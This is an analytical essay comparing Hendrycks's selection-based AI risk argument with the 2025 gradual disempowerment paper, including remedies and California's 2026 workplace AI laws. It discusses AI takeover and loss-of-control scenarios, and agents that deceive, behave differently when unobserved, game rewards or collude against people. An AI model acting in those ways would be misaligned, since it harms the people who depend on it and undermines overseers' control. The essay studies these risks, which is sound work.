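Hendrycks has since adopted an institutional account himself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control". It was published in March, two months after the first version of the gradual disempowerment paper, and is mostly about national security, particularly how states might deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. It presents erosion as one of three ways of losing control. The others are that somebody deliberately releases a dangerous agent, or that automated AI research outruns its safeguards.

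In the erosion account, AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then move on to running projects, departments and supply chains. Each improvement makes business faster and more complicated, so firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, society depends on AI as much as on its power grid and can't switch it off, and a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be defenceless against its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that people give up power through many small decisions that save time or money, without AI ever seizing it.

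The 2025 argument doesn't mention natural selection or require selfish AI, but it keeps the 2023 paper's competitive pressure and even some of its wording. In 2023 Hendrycks wrote that companies and countries that resist or "barter with" the trend would lose to their competitors. In the later report, firms have little choice but to go along with market pressures "rather than barter with them".

But it mainly explains how people would lose control, which is only half of the 2025 argument. The other half is why an economy outside their control would treat them badly. Kulveit and colleagues answer that it would no longer need them. A passenger has no control over an aeroplane either, but she is protected because the airline wants her fare and the pilots want to land safely themselves. Someone who worries about people in an automated economy has to explain what would happen to them once nobody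 needed what they could offer.

Researchers had paid less attention to this kind of loss than to AI systems that behave in ways that undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, calls the first "passive" loss of control and the second "active." Concern about passive loss draws partly on research into automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated recommendation too readily.

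The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control. Taken literally, this definition excludes the example of the two groups of firms even from the passive category, because every agent remains under its own firm's control. People may still lose control over the economy that the firms make up together, and a regulator who checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

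### What the institutional argument gained

Boudry and Friederich objected that people choose which AI systems spread, as breeders choose among dogs. This is a serious problem for Hendrycks's argument but not for the gradual disempowerment argument, which still applies if people choose every agent and choose well. Domesticating AI successfully might even speed up disempowerment, because a sensible manager gives more decisions to agents that have proved honest and reliable.

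A critic can raise the same objection about institutions. People decide what a company may own, what taxes it pays and whom it must compensate for harm. Firms are arguably easier to control than AI agents, since there are fewer of them and they have to publish accounts. If a government taxed the bold firms until they grew by only 2% a year, selection for delegation would stop. But the country would also lose most of its economic growth, and the government might not accept that while other countries kept theirs. Domestication is therefore still a possible answer to the 2025 argument, but governments would have to do it while competing with one another.

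Another gain is that the 2025 argument applies even if engineers learn to make AI do what its owners want. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they will. Hendrycks's fears mostly concern the other 30%, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger in both cases. How much this adds to the total risk depends on how likely people are to lose their influence when their AI is obedient. If that likelihood is 30%, it adds 21 percentage points. If Davidson is right that honest AI advisers would warn people in time, the likelihood might be only 1%, which would add less than one point.

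The 2025 argument also rests on evidence about human societies. Hendrycks illustrates selfishness with lions that kill their rivals' cubs and a fluke that takes over the brains of ants. Those examples give historians little to study, but they can investigate whether states that needed mass armies were quicker to extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues also use evidence about companies, quoting Leggett (2021), who argues that corporations already have many of the legal rights of people without the morality that restrains people. He adds that where regulation is weak, a corporation may be legally obliged to harm human welfare if that serves its shareholders.

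This evidence is seriously limited because every state and company anyone has studied was run by people. Researchers are therefore extrapolating from societies that needed people somewhat less to societies that might not need them at all. The social sciences also offer many mechanisms, so it is easy to pick the ones that point towards disempowerment. Even so, modern governments are a better guide to future governments than animal behaviour is to future software.

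The last gain is a list of things to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes from people, and how common and how deep relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

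Several of these would be hard to measure. If Alder's purchasing agent saves the company £1 million a year, the accounts will show £1 million of extra profit for the shareholders, and a statistician would have to decide how much to credit to AI. Tax law became complicated long before language models existed, so its complexity alone wouldn't show AI's influence. If a manager always signs what an agent recommends, a statistician could count the manager as making all of the decisions or none of them.

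A good measure might also be hard to interpret. In the example of the two groups, a survey would correctly show delegation rising from 50% to 61% over ten years, but that increase alone couldn't show whether the change was bad for people. Kulveit and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to tell helpful assistance from harmful replacement, and where the points of no return lie. Until someone solves them, the measurements could reveal a trend without showing when to worry. Hendrycks offers less, since he proposes no comparable way to track how far selection has already gone.

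### What it lost

Kulveit and colleagues leave open what AI systems will be like. That choice produced the gains and also most of the losses, because their argument applies to more possible futures but is less specific about each one.

The 2025 paper has no general formula. Hendrycks can apply the Price equation to any population that meets the Lewontin conditions, whereas the 2025 paper gives separate accounts of the economy, the state and culture. A reader can find each account plausible without knowing how to combine them.

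This loss is smaller than it looks, because the equation doesn't predict which traits will succeed, and it applies to firms as well as agents. It is less useful for states. There are only about 200 of them, they rarely disappear, and they adopt new policies far more often than new states replace them. Most of the change would therefore appear in the part of the equation that measures changes within individual states, and the equation doesn't explain what causes those changes. Predicting how governments will behave requires a theory of politics.

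The 2025 paper also lacks a prediction about the character of AI agents. Hendrycks expects them to become deceptive, difficult to switch off, inclined to acquire resources and good at winning affection. Researchers can test a new model for these traits, and could compare models over ten years to see whether the traits are spreading. The 2025 paper gives them few traits to test for, because its argument allows AI systems to be honest or dishonest, charming or dull.

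Hendrycks's predictions are less definite than that list suggests, however, because he accepts that selection may favour sharing power as well as hoarding it. A theory that can explain both outcomes is hard to disprove. The 2025 paper's argument concerns institutions, so it may also be a mistake to expect it to predict how individual agents will behave. A complete account would still need some of that detail, because institutions will consist partly of AI systems, and a tax office full of deceptive agents would be far harder to reform than one full of honest ones.

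The most important loss is a direct explanation of why things should end badly. Hendrycks argues that selfish AI systems would gain by taking resources from people, whereas an institution that no longer needs people merely has no reason to help them. In the example of the two groups, the economy is almost ten times its original size after thirty years, so about a tenth of it could give everyone their original standard of living. Indifference doesn't obviously explain why people would lose even that tenth.

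One reply comes from Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite. If AI workers multiply very quickly, competition for resources could make basic necessities unaffordable, and people could become too weak to defend their property. The other comes from Critch, whom they also quote and who thinks that harm could come as a by-product. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth in a way that leads to human extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination of these. He expects industries to become able to sustain an economy without people, and places most of the probability between 2030 and 2040. He gives this as his personal belief, and the quoted passage doesn't include a derivation of the 50% figure.

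Neither reply requires hostility. Hendrycks notes that few people want to harm gorillas, but human activity has put them at risk of extinction. People, however, start with property, lawmaking power and control over employment, which gorillas never had. The comparison explains why nobody might rescue people who had lost their property and legal protection, but not how they would lose them. On this point, the 2023 argument is stronger if its premise about selfish AI is true, because a selfish system would have a motive to take those protections away.

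Finally, the institutional argument gives engineers less to do. An engineer at an AI company who reads Hendrycks can test whether an agent behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching, and refuse to release it if it does. Kulveit and colleagues think such work won't be enough. Engineers can't change a tax system the way they can retrain a model, and might reasonably decide to work on something else.

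However, an argument can be correct even if its audience can't easily act on it, and engineers who believed that they alone could solve the problem might do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues now make a similar point, calling managing AI risk "not primarily a technical challenge". They distinguish tame problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from wicked ones, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Getting today's AI to follow instructions is tame, while steering a rapidly evolving population of AI systems is wicked. Engineers have also found some work to do. For example, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations was an attempt to measure one kind of disempowerment inside a product.

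### What the label covers

People use the term "gradual disempowerment" in different senses. In the narrow sense it means only the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. More broadly, it could mean any slow loss of human power, including Hendrycks's 2023 scenario, where selfish agents spread over many years, and perhaps a slow takeover by a small group of people who own the AI.

In one online discussion, a critic suggested writing "disempowerment which is gradual" for the broad sense of "gradual disempowerment", out of concern that people with quite different beliefs would gather under one label and each imagine that the others agreed with them. Somebody replied that such clarifications would never end. One person might take "gradual" to mean more than ten years when the writer meant five, or take "disempowerment" to mean a total loss of power when the writer meant a large one. Readers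 might also translate the clumsy phrase back into the familiar one. The person who replied thought it was enough to clear up misunderstandings when they occur.

That may be enough in a conversation, where anyone can ask what the speaker means. It works less well when someone counts how many experts share a worry. Suppose ten experts tell a government that they are worried about gradual disempowerment. Four expect obedient AI to destroy workers' bargaining power, four expect deceptive AI systems to gain influence slowly, and two expect a few billionaires to end up in charge. An official who hears only the label might conclude that all ten support spending the budget on better tests for deception, though those tests would address the main worry of only four.

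## What each argument says should be done

Hendrycks wants people to find and remove unsafe AI systems before they spread, so tests for deception are close to what he recommends. Kulveit and colleagues also want remedies aimed at companies, governments and culture, though they admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Training, inspecting and policing AI agents

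Hendrycks doesn't expect any single remedy to be enough. He compares his proposals to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but can cover one another's gaps if the holes are in different places. The remedies have to be of different kinds, because an agent that recognises when it is being tested could exploit the same weakness in ten behavioural tests.

One safeguard is a better training objective, the rule that rewards or penalises an agent's behaviour during training. Objectives are easy to get wrong. Hendrycks retells a story about a dog in Paris that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine in 1908. People later realised that the dog was pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them and be rewarded again. An AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets forever, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Even an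 objective that works as intended could preserve the moral mistakes of its time, as one written in the 1960s would have preserved that decade's racism.

To avoid committing an AI system to one moral theory, Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament", an idea from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, for example 40% for utilitarianism, 30% for Kant's ethics and 30% for virtue ethics. The utilitarians might be willing to replace people, and the Kantians might not care whether people's lives went well, but the two groups could agree to keep people and make them as happy as possible. That would be better for us than what either group would do alone.

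Hendrycks claims only that such a parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely. The outcome also depends on who sets the weights. No theory has a majority in his example, but if a developer raised utilitarianism's weight from 40% to 51% and the parliament decided by simple majority, the utilitarians would no longer have to bargain.

Objectives can't remove bad behaviour that an agent shows only when nobody is checking. Volkswagen's cars, for example, passed emissions tests because their software recognised the tests and changed how the engine ran. Hendrycks therefore wants safeguards inside the agent. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that reviews the actions the agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones, whether or not anyone is watching. The module works only if the agent can't disable it.

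Researchers could also inspect an agent's internal workings for signs of deception or harmful plans. Hendrycks warns that neural networks may be too complex for people to understand, so other neural networks might have to inspect them, and people would have to trust those networks. An agent might also sincerely believe that a dangerous plan is safe, he warns, so checking its honesty would not reveal the danger. People deceive themselves too. In one survey he cites, 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field.

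Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would join forces, with human help, whenever one of them tried to seize control. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective that holds a monopoly on legitimate force. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that early humans kept would-be tyrants in check in a similar way. Hendrycks accepts that the proposal fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the systems joined forces against people instead.

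To prevent that, he suggests making AI systems depend on people, perhaps by designing them to work properly only when people are doing well. He compares this to coral, which receives up to 90% of the organic material its algae produce and shelters them in return. But unlike the algae, AI systems would gain nothing from this dependence, and he expects that evolutionary pressure may eventually lead them to escape it.

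Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a new design before an airline can use it, and deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in two decades. But many aviation rules followed fatal crashes, and he thinks AI rules have to come before a disaster. He adds that laws matter little if nobody enforces them or if the enforcers break them.

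### Four kinds of remedy for institutions

Kulveit and colleagues divide their proposals into measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence and aligning whole systems.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, among other indicators. They would also track how often AI takes part in lobbying, because lobbying turns economic power into political power. They suggest testing new models for their ability to sway people's emotions or invent ideologies, since most existing tests concern science and mathematics.

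Some related measurements now exist. Two people who co-wrote the paper helped study how 1.5 million conversations with Claude might distort people's judgement. Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research Claude leads, which roughly measures who makes the decisions. Neither measurement covers a whole economy or government.

The proposed limits include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. The taxes could support people directly or subsidise human work in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A limit usually means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the harder companies will try to evade the limit. If only some countries adopt the limits, the countries where people have the least influence may become the richest.

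Strengthening human influence could mean faster and more representative democratic procedures, or AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Another proposal is conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a decision goes a particular way. Suppose a town council is considering a fully automated factory. One market could predict employment in five years if the council approves the factory, and another if the council refuses. Traders get their money back in the market whose condition isn't met. The gap between the two predictions would help the council, but it could also mislead. If the council is more likely to approve the factory when the economy is strong, predicted employment might be higher under approval because of the economy rather than the factory.

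Giving voters more influence wouldn't necessarily get them what they want in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues warn that direct democracy could make a government more vulnerable to a culture that had already drifted away from human interests.

The last kind of remedy is mostly a research programme. Kulveit and colleagues call it "ecosystem alignment" and want to draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. They say we lack a compelling vision of how very capable AI could become part of society while people keep meaningful influence. A modest start might be to simulate a town in which every firm and government office uses obedient AI agents, and see which rules preserve the influence residents have through their incomes and votes. The results would only be as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about how firms and officials behave.

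### What would change at Alder

Alder would gladly pay for an inspection that caught its purchasing agent ordering unsafe wiring, because Alder would be liable for the fires. Competition might even lead other companies to adopt such inspections. It is less likely to lead them to inspect marketing agents whose exaggerations increase lamp sales. If Alder gave its own marketing agent an artificial conscience, a rival whose agent lacked one could win contracts by exaggerating. The conscience probably wouldn't save the human buyer's job either, since few developers would program an agent to treat replacing her as immoral.

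An alliance of agents could do more. If suppliers' agents shared records of who had cheated and refused to deal with the cheats, Alder's rival would have a strong reason not to cheat. But the agents could also refuse to deal with human buyers for answering too slowly.

The remedies in the 2025 paper would do more for the buyer, but would also cost more. Suppose she costs Alder £45,000 a year and an agent costs £20,000. With a subsidy of £25,000, funded by a tax on AI revenue, Alder could keep her at no extra cost. The subsidy would have to rise as agents got cheaper, to £40,000 if the price fell to £5,000, and her job would last only as long as politicians kept funding it.

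A law requiring a person to approve every supply contract might add £1 to the cost of a £40 lamp. Alder wouldn't be at a disadvantage against domestic rivals, who would pay the same, but a foreign rival could undercut every domestic maker. The government could charge £1 on each imported lamp whose maker didn't use human approval, but customs officers can't tell from a lamp whether a person approved the wiring contract. The charge also wouldn't help Alder sell lamps abroad.

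Measurement would be the easiest remedy to maintain. Reporting how many decisions its agents make would cost Alder very little, so rivals that did not report would gain little advantage. But even accurate annual reports would not stop Alder from replacing the rest of its staff.

### Where the two programmes agree and conflict

Both programmes depend on international cooperation because of foreign rivals. Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to end the competitive pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues say limits on AI will work only if countries coordinate.

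Hendrycks shows why with an imagined war. Commanders on each side think that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy does so. Each side may reasonably take the risk. If both do, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%. If both refrain, neither faces that risk or gives the other an advantage. He takes hope from treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although countries would find it hard to check what one another's AI systems were doing.

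Both programmes would also restrict the rights of AI systems. Hendrycks would give them no rights for several decades, since a right not to be switched off would prevent people from removing dangerous ones. He would also avoid building systems that can suffer, so that nobody has to choose between human safety and the systems' welfare. Kulveit and colleagues would restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. This would slow the loss of human wealth to AI systems, but it wouldn't stop them from replacing human buyers, since an obedient agent can do that without owning anything.

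The two arguments conflict most clearly over the AI Leviathan, Hendrycks's proposal that AI systems police one another because people may be too slow or too weak to do it. If AI systems took over the policing, governments would need people less, even if every one of those systems was honest. Hendrycks's remedy for selfish AI could therefore worsen the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

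AI delegates show the same tension within the 2025 programme. Suppose everyone in Alder's town has one. When Alder applies to build a data centre, the delegates read 2,000 pages of plans overnight, find that it would use much of the town's water, and negotiate a limit. The residents would probably have missed this on their own, so the delegates have given them real influence. Ten years later, the residents may no longer know how to read a planning application, and the council may accept only objections in the format that delegates use.

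The gain could also shrink as delegates become common. Alder would have its own delegate, perhaps a better one than residents can afford. If the two sides' delegates cancelled each other out, residents would have no more influence than before but still couldn't manage without their delegates.

Selection would act on delegates too. A resident can see whether her delegate won a lower water limit, but not whether the delegate lied to get it. If people choose delegates by results, the ones that bluff may spread, as Hendrycks expects of agents in general. So the 2025 programme needs part of the 2023 one, because delegates are useful only if people can tell whether they are honest. Residents would also be safer if they could easily overrule or replace a delegate, and if the council still had to hear anyone who came without one.

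### Laws that require a human decision

California has begun to require people to make certain decisions. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output. The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data behind the decision.

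In an OECD survey, 90% of American managers said they already had at least one automated management tool, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the law usefully requires the employer to show that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. But "primarily" will cause trouble because the law doesn't define it, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. The reviewer may also use the same data as the system. If an agent recommends firing a buyer because the order log shows that she is slow, a manager can check the same log and sign without learning that she was training two colleagues. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than a careful review costs, though the authorities can also seek punitive damages in court.

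Newsom had vetoed a broader version in October 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom thought it would burden businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools". That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later removed a provision letting workers sue for damages themselves. This narrowing fits the warning that costly limits meet resistance, but a narrower law may also be easier to enforce.

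SB 947 also exempts automated systems that employers need to meet federal requirements for defence and national security work. Competition between countries, a concern in both papers, is strongest in this area.

Another new law, AB 1979, lets hospitals and clinics use AI for advice but not as a replacement for a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes another that bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Both laws protect more of the human role than SB 947, which stops a machine from firing Alder's buyer but lets a manager replace her with a machine.

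California will also collect official data on displacement. From 1 January 2027, companies that must give notice of a mass layoff will have to say whether AI or other automation substantially caused it. The state will publish totals every quarter, according to National Law Review's *California Expands Cal-WARN Notice Requirements for AI-Related Workforce Reductions*. Mondaq's *Workplace AI Just Got More Complicated* mentions an existing AI Unemployment Tracker that covers whole sectors. Both cover jobs, which are only one source of people's influence.

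The notices will miss much of the change because they generally cover only layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days. An early draft, described in National Law Review's *California Legislature Proposes 90-Day Layoff Notice Requirement Due to Employer’s AI Use*, would also have required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because AI had taken it over. The final law omits this requirement but orders a report by January 2028 that may recommend such notices. If a tenth of Alder's remaining staff left each year and agents took over their work, its staff would fall from 300 to about 105 in ten years without Alder ever having to file a notice.
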